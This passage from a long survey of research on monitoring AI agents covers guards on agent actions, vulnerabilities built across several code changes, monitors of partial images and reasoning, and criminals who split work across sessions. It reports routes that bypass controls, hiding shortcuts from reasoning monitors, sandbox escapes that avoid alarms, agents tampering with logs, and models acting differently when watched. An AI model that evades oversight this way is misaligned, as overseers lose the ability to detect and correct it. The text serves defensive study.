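| In the kernel | Bypassed | Bypassed | One of two checked | Checked |

A control inside the agent's software therefore checked seven of the 15 actions. If a guard there caught 95 per cent of the harmful calls it read, and harmful actions were spread in the same way, it would catch 0.95 × 7/15, or about 44 per cent, of all harmful actions. The researchers chose the actions to exercise different routes, so 7/15 is not an estimate for real traffic. An attacker who knows where the guard is placed needs only one unchecked route, so the average hardly matters in that case.

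Adding a gateway to the control inside the agent's software did not help, since both missed the same eight actions. The kernel control missed all seven tool calls and one network message, so together with a control inside the agent's software it would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. But the kernel control has much less information, so it could detect that a script opened two tables, but not that joining them identifies patients.

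The runs covered only four of the 15 routes, and Toyoda and colleagues worked out the rest from the designs. By that analysis, five routes bypass every control above the kernel, including background processes that keep running after the tool call has returned. "Checked" means only that the action went through the control, and its decision may still have been wrong.

Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. For example, Codex's Auto-review skips sandboxed actions, which is reasonable as long as the sandbox contains them and the harm to be prevented would occur outside it.

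### Calls that turn harmful later

Even a guard that checks every action has to judge each call before its consequences are known. Xiong and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets up a computer to render lighting for a video game. Later, the agent proposes installing a new graphics driver so that it can train a model on the same machine. The update is routine, but it would break the rendering software. The guard has to infer this conflict from the relevant facts in the agent's history.

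The researchers' guard, Vanguard, first writes a forecast of how the run might continue, then uses it to judge the call. They compared Vanguard with a version trained without forecasting and with one given a summary of what actually happened next, which a deployed guard could not have.

| | Attacks that succeeded, LPS-Bench | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Honest tasks completed, AgentDojo |
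|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 84.2% | 16.6% | 68.0% |
| Guard without forecasting | 21.1% | 9.2% | 52.6% |
| Guard with its own forecast | 7.5% | 5.4% | 68.0% |
| Guard with the true future | 5.3% | 4.1% | 68.0% |

Forecasting made the guard safer and less obstructive, and giving it the true future instead of a forecast added little. So on these benchmarks, the guard could predict most of what it needed from the steps so far.

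Prediction fails when the assistant's later calls are not yet determined. In the two-piece example, once the assistant has loaded the northern admissions, it is equally likely to download either register, so no forecast can do better than chance. But the guard can allow the first call and still block the matching download, provided that the download also passes through the guard.

The hard case is an irreversible call followed by a harmful step somewhere else. Suppose the hospital approves an email of anonymous admissions data to a research partner, and a month later a council publishes a register with matching columns. On the day of the email, nothing the guard could have consulted, including the trace, showed any sign of harm. The guard could have stopped that email only by also stopping similar emails that never lead to harm. The hospital can still lower the risk by sending less detail,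 such as age bands instead of dates of birth, so that fewer records would match a register published later.

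## Can reviewers catch a vulnerability built up over several code changes?

Software teams build programs through many small changes. A developer or coding agent submits each change, a reviewer reads it, and the team merges it into the shared codebase. Changes that each look routine can together create a vulnerability, but the defender can inspect or run the combined code.

### An attack that works only after the third change

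*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains 199 chains of three code changes. Each change looks like an ordinary feature or bug fix, but together the three create a security hole, such as a way for users to see private data or gain extra permissions. The chains cover 31 types of vulnerability in ten web applications.

A coding agent receives the three tasks one at a time, each in a new session. It doesn't remember the earlier sessions, but it can read the code written in them. After the third task, a program starts the finished application in an isolated container and tries a fixed attack on it. The application counts as vulnerable only if the attack works, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Steinberg and Gal repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand and confirmed all of them.

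Each chain also has a reference version of its three changes. The researchers kept a chain only if the attack failed on the reference version after the first and second changes and worked after the third. Even a good test for the attack therefore finds nothing until all three changes are in place, because the vulnerability doesn't exist before then.

This condition doesn't rule out a third change that is harmful by itself. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) applied a stricter rule to 208 attacks on ten open-source projects. Each attack had to work with all its pieces present and fail if any one was missing, and the software still had to pass its ordinary tests.

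### Three tasks or one request

The finished code was exploitable in 53 to 86 per cent of MOSAIC-Bench chains, depending on which of nine agents wrote it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate and GPT 5.3 the highest. The agents refused only two tasks across all these runs.

Steinberg and Gal then gave four of the agents the whole change as one request, and the rate fell to between 0 and 20.4 per cent. The two Claude models refused most of these requests, while the two GPT models mostly wrote a safe version of the feature.

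But the single request described how the finished software should behave, including the insecure part, while the three separate tasks never stated what they would produce together. The researchers worded the single request as an ordinary task, yet several of the refusals they quote cite the vulnerability as a reason. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of splitting a task and leaving its outcome unstated.

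In a further test, each agent kept all three requests and its own work in one continuous session, to see whether the agents had failed because they forgot the earlier tasks. The table shows the share of chains that ended in exploitable code. The single-session figures are calculated from the drops that Steinberg and Gal report.

| Agent | Three sessions | One session with memory | One request | Share of the gap that memory closed |
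|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 86% | 63% | 20% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 43% | 0% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 43% | 2% | 20% |
| GPT 5.4 | 62% | 60% | 9% | 4% |

Steinberg and Gal say that memory closed about half of the gap between the split tasks and the single request, but their figures for these four agents imply between 4 and 35 per cent. Memory made little difference to the Gemini and Kimi agents, which did not take the single-request test.

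Forgetting therefore explains only a minority of the failures. The two-piece proof gave its monitor the harmful pairs in advance, but these agents had to work out what the pieces would do together. They were also trying to finish a task, and nobody had asked them to look for harm. A reviewer asked to do that might do better with the same material.

### Reviewing the combined change

Steinberg and Gal gave reviewers the combined change from each chain, which shows every line the three tasks added or removed. Ten reviewer setups received ordinary instructions to act as a senior engineer and approve or decline the change. On average, they approved 24.8 per cent of the confirmed vulnerabilities. Gemini 3 Flash approved the fewest (9.5 per cent), and a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 approved the most (38.2 per cent).

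Access to the full codebase lowered the average to 16.4 per cent. It roughly halved the rate for the Claude and GPT reviewers and made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers also tried telling five reviewers to act as security testers, try to construct a concrete attack, and approve the change only if they failed. The table gives the share of confirmed vulnerabilities that each reviewer approved. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, is not among the ten above.

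| Reviewer | Combined change, ordinary instructions | Full codebase, ordinary instructions | Combined change, security-tester instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |

For four of the five models, all except GPT 5.4, the new instruction helped more than access to the codebase did. Gemma did worse with the full codebase, perhaps because the extra code made it focus less on the change.

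People respond to instructions in a similar way. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them software engineers, to review a change that contained two vulnerabilities. Those told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect them. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in that change.

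Specialised security tools have a more mixed record. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 265 real vulnerabilities, nearly all with the original change that introduced the flaw. Recall ranged from 32.5 to 78.1 per cent across eight models. Running GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI's Codex Security tool lowered its recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Running Claude Opus 5.5 inside Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised its recall by 7.7 points. The tools changed both the prompts and the amount of computation allowed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the prompts.

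### Tools that match known patterns

Many teams also use static analysers, programs that search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Steinberg and Gal ran one, Semgrep, on the finished code of all 199 chains, and it flagged 43.7 per cent. It caught 24 of 35 flaws in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation, but only 21 of 59 logic flaws, such as missing permission checks. These figures may overstate detection, because any security warning counted, even if it didn't concern the vulnerability in question.

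Analysers did worse on vulnerabilities that developers had introduced by accident. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) traced 15 serious vulnerabilities in Python projects back to the changes that created them, typically about three changes over two months. The analysers Semgrep and Bandit caught two of the 15 when they scanned the project after each contributing change, and four when they scanned the codebase just before the fix. Majumdar chose cases in which every change looked harmless, which makes a low detection rate for single changes likely, and 15 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The result for the complete codebase is more informative, because the tools scanned all the code and still missed 11 vulnerabilities. They search for dangerous operations, so they have nothing to match when the flaw is a missing check.

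### False alarms

A reviewer that declined every change would catch every vulnerability in MOSAIC-Bench, so false positives matter too. Steinberg and Gal measured them for only one reviewer, the small Gemma model with the security-tester instructions. It detected 88.4 per cent of the chains and cost about $0.001 per review, less than a hundredth as much as the larger reviewers. It declined 28 of 608 changes that eight open-source projects had merged in 2025, a false-positive rate of 4.6 per cent per change. The rate ranged from zero in two of the projects to 12 per cent in another.

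Even at that rate, if one change in 1,000 were harmful, the reviewer would raise about 52 false alarms for each vulnerability it caught.

The two figures also come from different kinds of material, since the harmful items were combinations of three changes and the harmless ones were single changes. If errors were independent and the reviewer treated a combination like three separate changes, the reviewer would flag a harmless combination about 13 per cent of the time (1 − 0.954³). A fairer test would use harmless combinations of three changes to the same applications.

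Stricter instructions may also make the larger reviewers reject more good code, but MOSAIC-Bench has no data on this. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured a related effect in six models reviewing short programs. When asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, the models rejected 5.4 percentage points more of the correct programs, or about two points more after Farrag corrected faulty labels. The number of bugs they missed barely changed. But these were ordinary bugs, and the models already caught about 99 per cent of them when asked only for a verdict, so there was little room for improvement.

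### Ordinary changes in between

MOSAIC-Bench also makes the reviewer's job easier by supplying only the three changes that together create the vulnerability. On a real project, they would be scattered among dozens of others. PRWeaver tests reviewers both with the related changes alone and with them mixed in among others. Its attacks are split into two to eight pieces, usually two or three, and a detection counts only if the report identifies the planted security problem.

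Splitting an attack into separate changes did not make it harder to detect. Across six combinations of reviewing tool and model, the detection rate was either the same as for a single large change or up to five percentage points higher. Splitting gives the reviewer several chances to catch the attack, and by the time the last piece arrives, the codebase already contains the others. A reviewer who can read the surrounding code is therefore partly checking the combined changes, even when the team submits them one at a time.

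Adding unrelated work had a much larger effect. Wang, Cheng and Xie mixed in 24 genuine changes from the same projects and tested three reviewing tools, all running Claude Haiku 4.5. The tools detected 50 to 60 per cent of the attacks when they reviewed each change as it arrived, but only 16 to 22 per cent when they reviewed the attack and the 24 other changes together. Without the unrelated changes, the combined review had detected 56 to 67 per cent.

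Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, and newer reviewers do better. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant 1,088 exploitable memory errors in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Reviewing agents then had to find and repair the flaws, and the researchers reran the original exploit on the repaired code. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 88 per cent and GPT-6 Sol 91 per cent.

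In 427 of these attacks, the flaw was in a series of 50 to 199 real changes, nearly always spread over at least two of them. The exploit still worked after 17 to 24 per cent of the reviews of these attacks. To isolate the effect of the surrounding history, the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the same 143 attacks in two forms. It caught 90 per cent when it received only the altered changes and those that depended on them, and 80 per cent when it received the full series.

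The two studies differ too much in models, languages and types of flaw to compare their detection rates directly, but both find that surrounding material can hide a vulnerability. Access to earlier changes can also help reviewers. In PRWeaver, detection fell by 4 to 11 points when the tools couldn't look them up. It seems better to let the reviewer look up history as needed than to put everything into one large review. A team could also group changes that affect the same code and review them together. This would resemble Sonnet 5's easier condition, except that the team would have to find the related changes without knowing where the flaw was.

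### Declining a change for the wrong reason

MOSAIC-Bench counts a vulnerability as detected whenever the reviewer declines the code, whatever the reason. A reviewer with ordinary instructions might therefore get credit for finding a vulnerability when it only objected to untidy code. The security-tester instructions require the reviewer to name a type of vulnerability, but the benchmark doesn't check whether the type is correct.

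Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, found that CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable changes but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16. Most of the gap came from the 14 changes that were missing a necessary check, of which CodeRabbit blocked nine and correctly explained three. It also identified none of the seven vulnerabilities that required evidence from files outside the change.

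If the reviewer names the wrong problem, the developer may fix that problem and resubmit the change with the vulnerability still in it. In 79 per cent of the CyberDual attacks that GPT-6 Sol failed to stop, it rejected the change but then edited the wrong code, so the exploit still worked. Discarding every rejected change would have stopped these attacks, but would also have lost good work whenever the reviewer wrongly rejected a change.

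A reviewer can also describe the code correctly and still miss the vulnerability. In one PRWeaver case, the reviewer accurately described both parts of an attack on a login feature, but took them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and reported no problem.

Using more than one reviewer helps because they miss different things. In MOSAIC-Bench, one Anthropic reviewer and one OpenAI reviewer would between them have declined all 199 chains. In CyberDual, GPT-6 Sol caught 69 per cent of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, and fewer than 3 per cent got past all three reviewers. Neither study measured how many good changes a combination of reviewers would reject.

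### Attackers who prepare for the reviewer

MOSAIC-Bench provides little evidence about how often vulnerabilities of this kind arise in practice. Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidate chains and kept 199, most often discarding chains because the attack did not work reliably on them. The rates therefore apply to chains selected because they can produce a vulnerability. All 199 chains involve web applications, so the results may not carry over to operating systems, mobile apps or machine-learning code. Newer models have also replaced those used as agents and most of those used as reviewers.

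The lack of an adaptive attacker is a bigger problem for the results on instructions. Steinberg and Gal selected the chains using reviewers with ordinary instructions and tested the security-tester instructions only afterwards. An attacker who knew about the stricter reviewer could likewise keep only the chains it approved. The approval rates of 3.0 to 17.6 per cent are therefore best read as estimates for attackers who expected an ordinary review. The new instruction is still worth adopting, since it needs no training and attackers would have to do extra work to get around it.

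### Running the finished product

Running the software can settle questions that reviewers get wrong when they only read the code. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to find fault, unanimously agreed that a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL was real. A single practical test showed that they were wrong.

Tests have to target the right behaviour, though. In CyberDual, a project's own test suite did not help reviewers find the planted flaws. All three reviewers ran it more often when they missed an attack than when they caught one, and it usually passed when they missed. Such suites mostly check that features work, and an exploitable program can have working features. Writing new test inputs was associated with catching attacks. Sonnet 5 wrote none in 60 per cent of its misses, compared with 27 per cent of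 its catches. This doesn't prove that the new tests caused the catches, because a reviewer who already suspects a piece of code is more likely to test it.

MOSAIC-Bench's test can't serve as an ordinary safeguard, because its designers knew which attack to try. A development team doesn't know this, but it can write down rules that should hold whatever anyone adds to the software, such as that customers can never read each other's records and ordinary users can never gain an administrator's permissions. The team could then run automated tests of those rules on the complete application after every merge. The tests would pass after the first two changes of a chain and could fail after the third, before the software is released. They would still miss any vulnerability that breaks a rule nobody thought to write down.

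## What do sketches, plans and written reasoning reveal?

A monitor has to read a plan, a half-drawn picture or a paragraph of reasoning and infer what the pipeline will do next, because nobody can run and attack these the way a development team can with a finished application. If the monitor infers correctly, it can raise an alarm early. In the asthma example, the assistant writes its plan before it opens any tables.

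### Readability and causal relevance

*Chain-of-Image Generation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for useful monitoring, both taken from research on language models. The artifact must be readable, meaning that a person or a model can understand it, and causally relevant, meaning that it shapes the final output. Approving a clear plan achieves nothing if the agent then ignores it, and a monitor can't use notes written in a private code, even when those notes control the result.

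One way to test whether an artifact affects the result is to change the artifact and see whether the result changes. If someone deleted "add district data" from the asthma assistant's plan and the assistant downloaded the register anyway, the plan would be a poor guide to what the assistant does.

Even an artifact that meets both conditions can leave something out. The asthma assistant followed its plan exactly, yet nothing in the plan indicated that names would end up beside diagnoses. A monitor therefore also depends on how complete the artifact is, which is harder to test because nobody has a list of what is missing.

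### Pictures built one concept at a time

Most image generators produce no readable intermediate output. A diffusion model, the most common kind, starts from random noise and refines the whole image at every step, so no single step corresponds to an object in the picture.

Kim and colleagues made the process readable by splitting it up. A language model turns the user's prompt into a list of short instructions, P₁ to Pₙ, each about one part of the picture. An image model draws a first picture from P₁ and then edits it once for each remaining instruction:

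I₁ = generate(P₁), and Iₜ = edit(Iₜ₋₁, Pₜ) for every later step.

To draw a red apple beside a yellow banana, the model might start with two grey placeholders, then fill in the apple, then the banana, and finally add the background. Each edit is supposed to leave the rest of the picture unchanged. A reviewer can read the full list of edits before the model draws anything and look at the picture after each one. In one of the paper's examples, the first layout had five trucks instead of four, and an extra instruction to delete one truck fixed the mistake.

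The researchers measured readability by having a vision model score whether an attribute was present before and after the step that should add it.

| Attribute | Score before its step | Score after its step |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 13.1 | 88.7 |
| Shape | 59.7 | 81.1 |
| Texture | 8.7 | 74.7 |

Shape starts higher because the placeholders already have roughly the right outline.

Researchers measured causal relevance by changing one instruction, for example from a red bowl to a blue one. The score for the new colour rose from 1.4 in the original sequence to 85.3 right after the changed step. It was 89.5 in the final picture, so the change lasted through all the later edits.

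Both tests checked only things that the instructions mentioned, not unrequested content in the pictures, which a safety monitor would most need to find. The causal test covered only colours. The judge was a model, so the scores don't directly show how well people can follow the steps.

The method does little harm to picture quality. Compared with drawing everything in one pass, it scored higher on one standard benchmark (94.8 against 89.9), about the same on a second, and lower on a third (82.9 against 86.4). However, it needs several calls to the image model for each picture.

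### Stopping an image before it is finished

An unfinished picture from an ordinary diffusion model can look like noise to a person but still contain information a detector can use. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, built a detector that is used after 15 of an image's 50 steps to determine whether to stop generating it.

The detector uses a calculation that these generators already perform. At every step, the generator runs once with the user's prompt and once without it, and uses the difference to steer the picture towards the prompt. The detector takes the same difference from one layer inside the generator:

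Dₜ = Hₜ(with prompt) − Hₜ(without prompt),

where Hₜ is the layer's activity at step t. It records Dₜ at steps 5, 10 and 15, summarises each channel of the layer by its average and its typical size, and feeds the summaries to a simple linear classifier. For each generator and each type of content, the researchers trained a separate classifier on 144 examples of that content and 256 harmless ones. They used no attack prompts in training.

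Tests of the detector covered five generators and used six collections of prompts for nudity and two for violence. Many of the prompts were written to get past safeguards. The table shows each detector's average recall when it flags 5 per cent of harmless prompts, with ranges across the five generators.

| Detector | What it reads | Recall per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Prompt | 25% |
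| GuardT2I | Prompt | 40–42% |
| Latent Guard | Prompt | 40–43% |
| DAG | Unfinished image state | 43–60% |
| Wukong | Unfinished image state | 76–87% |
| IGD | Unfinished image state | 76–91% |
| Li and colleagues' detector | Unfinished image state | 92–96% |

All four detectors that read the unfinished state did at least as well as those that read only the prompt, and three did far better. Using only step 5, the new detector already had a recall of 88 per cent for nudity and 85 per cent for violence. Waiting until step 15 and combining all three readings mainly reduced false alarms. With thresholds set on a separate group of harmless prompts, the combined version flagged 4.2 per cent of harmless prompts, while single-step versions flagged 10 to 16 per cent.

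Stopping at step 15 saved 61 to 72 per cent of the time needed to generate an image. On the slowest generator, it cut the time from 62 seconds to 23. But this saving applies only to images that the detector stops. If one prompt in 100 were unsafe, the detector would stop about 95 unsafe images and 495 harmless ones in every 10,000 requests. The provider would save roughly 4 per cent of its total computing time, mostly by stopping harmless images.

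False alarms are more common when a harmless prompt resembles an unsafe one. The detector flagged 5.3 per cent of 1,600 such harmless prompts with one generator and 8.3 per cent with another, even after the researchers adapted it with 200 similar prompts.

The main comparison doesn't include a detector that inspects the finished picture, so it can't show whether an unfinished state reveals more than the final output. A provider that checks every picture before releasing it might catch just as many unsafe cases, only later and with more computation. The researchers also labelled prompts as unsafe whether or not the resulting picture was, so the scores measure how well the unfinished state reveals unsafe prompts rather than unsafe pictures.

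Harmless elements can also combine into a harmful picture. A well-known politician, a handshake and a pile of banknotes are each unremarkable, but together they can falsely depict a bribe. A step check on Kim and colleagues' separate instructions could pass all three. A cumulative check could look at the picture so far after every edit, which their method makes easy. Neither study tested this. Kim and colleagues measured whether pictures matched their prompts, and Li and colleagues used types of content that a single prompt can request outright. Their scores therefore reveal little about sketches that are harmless until someone combines them.

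### Text that forms all at once

Most language models write one word after another. A diffusion language model instead starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, and it can blank out uncertain words and try again. Its last internal state therefore may not reflect everything that happened in earlier steps.

In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier states help a safety classifier. They trained one linear classifier on the last state and another on the average of all the states. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, on two collections of prompts.

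| Model | WildGuardMix, last state | WildGuardMix, all states | ToxicChat, last state | ToxicChat, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |

The earlier states helped in seven of the eight comparisons, but usually by less than two points. For three of the models, the gain on ToxicChat was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. For two models, classifiers trained on WildGuardMix and tested on a third collection scored 1.5 to 2.5 points lower when they used all the states.

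The earlier states were more useful for showing when the classifier was likely to be wrong. At each step s, the classifier gives a margin dₛ, which is positive on one side of its decision boundary and negative on the other. Liu and colleagues call a step hesitant if the margin is close to zero, and count the hesitant steps:

n = the number of steps with |dₛ| < τ,

where τ is a small fixed distance. As n rose, the classifier's F1 fell, with a gap of about 30 points between the cases with the fewest hesitant steps and those with the most. D²-Monitor uses this count to decide which cases to send to a larger classifier, which then reads only the hesitant stretch. This raised F1 by 1.4 to 3.5 points over the best of eight alternatives when the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts.

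Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small guard model that reads text, did better on unfamiliar prompts. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 80.4 on ToxicChat, while D²-Monitor scored at most 75.3. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could evade the larger classifier with inputs that keep hesitation low.

The labels in this study, as in the image study, describe the prompt. If the asthma request were a test item, its correct label would be "safe", because the analyst asked for an ordinary report. These experiments therefore support reading early states to find malicious requests, but they provide no evidence about harm an agent causes while carrying out an innocent one.

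### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is readable without a special detector and can explain an ambiguous action, such as downloading the register. If the assistant writes about finding each postcode's district, the download is probably harmless. If it writes about looking up names, a monitor can stop the run before the join.

This helps explain why *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read reasoning outperform those that read only actions. The paper also reports that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. It also tested weak monitors on strong agents, which matters because a developer's newest model may have no equally capable monitor. A weak monitor improved when it had more computation for its own reasoning, and it improved more when it could also read the agent's reasoning.

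Developers can also give the monitor more reasoning to examine. They can ask the agent follow-up questions and show the monitor the reasoning behind its replies, or they can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall.

Reading an agent's reasoning helps most when its actions look ordinary, but that is also when relying on the reasoning is riskiest. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. If an agent copies a file for a bad purpose and gives a good one in its reasoning, the monitor has no other evidence of the real purpose.

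Whether written reasoning affects a model's answer depends partly on whether the model needs it. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may write an explanation that played no part in the solution. Researchers therefore measure how hard a problem a model can solve without written reasoning. They also measure controllability, the model's ability to change its written reasoning when told to, for example by leaving out a topic. A model with high controllability could write reasoning that reads well but omits the important part.

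OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reported that leading models have little control over their written reasoning and called this reassuring. The company's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), is less reassuring. It found that models can gain more control through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, or through training on text that other models wrote. Models that predict text better also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

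### How training can spoil the evidence

If developers punish a model for what it writes, they can remove the evidence of bad behaviour without changing the behaviour. Suppose a model earns one extra point by taking a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem, and the developer adds a three-point penalty. If the penalty applies to reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can leave the shortcut out of its reasoning and still gain the point. The developer could instead penalise the shortcut itself, using a separate check of the model's actions that detects it half the time. Taking the shortcut would then lose the model half a point on average.

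| Behaviour | Average score, penalty on the reasoning | Average score, penalty on the action |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | −2 | −0.5 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning leaves out | 1 | −0.5 |

Training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest. When the penalty is on the reasoning, the model scores highest by taking a shortcut and not mentioning it. Penalising the action instead makes avoiding shortcuts score highest, even though the check misses half of them. But if the check finds shortcuts by reading the reasoning, unmentioned shortcuts score highest again, as in the middle column.

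Developers can put training pressure on written reasoning without meaning to, as OpenAI did when it graded the reasoning of several models during training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in its analyses, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

The damage probably depends on how strong the pressure is and what it targets. OpenAI expects that enough pressure would make reasoning harder to monitor, and it still aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning.

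Some developers may have good reasons to use training that makes a model's reasoning less informative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses one such method in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The method, process supervision, trains a model on the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers, and might make models safer despite this effect. The forum recommends further research and leaves open whether the trade-off would be worthwhile.

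If a company trained its agents to write plans that reviewers approve, the agents could learn to leave out whatever reviewers object to. A plan is more reliable evidence if the software enforces it, for example by blocking every tool call that the plan doesn't list, so that an agent can't take a step it left out.

### The UK measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. Its researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. The institute had predicted in May that such properties would erode.

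*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article from the technology desk of a Chinese news site, reports a test of how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the previous best model tested, the estimate was about six minutes.

In another test, models were told to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

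In a third experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out. For earlier models, the figure was below 15 per cent. For a newer model, which the institute calls DERWENT, it was 32 per cent.

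The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. It escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure can be used to predict what customers would see.

The rise from 15 to 45 per cent may mean that the newer model is better at escaping rather than better at hiding, because an attempt counts only if the model both escapes and avoids an alarm. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. It never read the model's reasoning, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed escapes a reasoning monitor would have caught.

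Models also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release evaluation, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. This makes all such measurements less certain, because a model may behave well in a test because it is being tested.

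### The case for reading it anyway

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that reasoning monitors can miss misbehaviour, but recommended using them alongside other safety methods. It also recommended that developers consider how their training decisions affect what the reasoning reveals.

The UK results do not rule out that view. Problems that take a student 40 minutes are much shorter than the tasks that agents now receive, some of which would take a skilled person days. An agent planning a long, complicated attack probably still has to write down much of the plan. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute considers monitoring most useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

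In some real incidents, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered its recorded reasoning.

Others expect the evidence to run out soon. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning did. The article predicts that within a year, reasoning monitors will very likely be unable to do their current job. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the possibility that models are becoming safer at the same time. If so, a weaker monitor would miss fewer harmful actions, but developers would find it harder to confirm that the models were safer.

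The evidence can also weaken and still be useful. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 runs and never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If it fails to mention 10 of the shortcuts, a run whose reasoning mentions none has about a 1.1 per cent chance of containing one (10 of 910). If a later version fails to mention 30, that chance nearly triples to about 3.2 per cent (30 of 930), but a mention still shows that the model took a shortcut.

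A cautious monitor could therefore rate an action as more suspicious because of bad reasoning, but not as less suspicious because of good reasoning. This would cause more false alarms. For example, when the asthma assistant downloads the register to count residents per district, its explanation is true, and a monitor that ignores it may stop a legitimate report.

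## What if the pieces are spread over separate sessions?

*Keep going bro you've got this*, published by the security group Cisco Talos in August 2026, analyzes prompt logs that criminals left on machines running AI coding tools. It reports that some criminals got past models' safeguards by splitting risky work over several sessions and files. The operators of one toolkit divided each intrusion among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that a model had objected.

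We can't tell from the logs how common splitting work across sessions is. It was one of several methods, and false claims to own the target system were among the most common. Talos published case studies without saying how many logs it had read or how many involved split work. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that Talos had the logs only because the criminals exposed them online by mistake. Careful criminals are therefore probably under-represented.

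Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a single operation in more detail. In September 2025, the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Software outside the model gave Claude separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, then combined the results across sessions. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, and banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. A smaller or slower campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer.

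Anthropic can see only the misuse it detects on its own models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of operating has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, but it presents its cases as the most notable, not as typical. A larger analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but includes only accounts with enough detail to study. A random sample of sessions wouldn't settle the question either, because each piece looks harmless on its own. A provider would have to examine the full histories of randomly chosen users.

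### Keeping each user's most suspicious prompts

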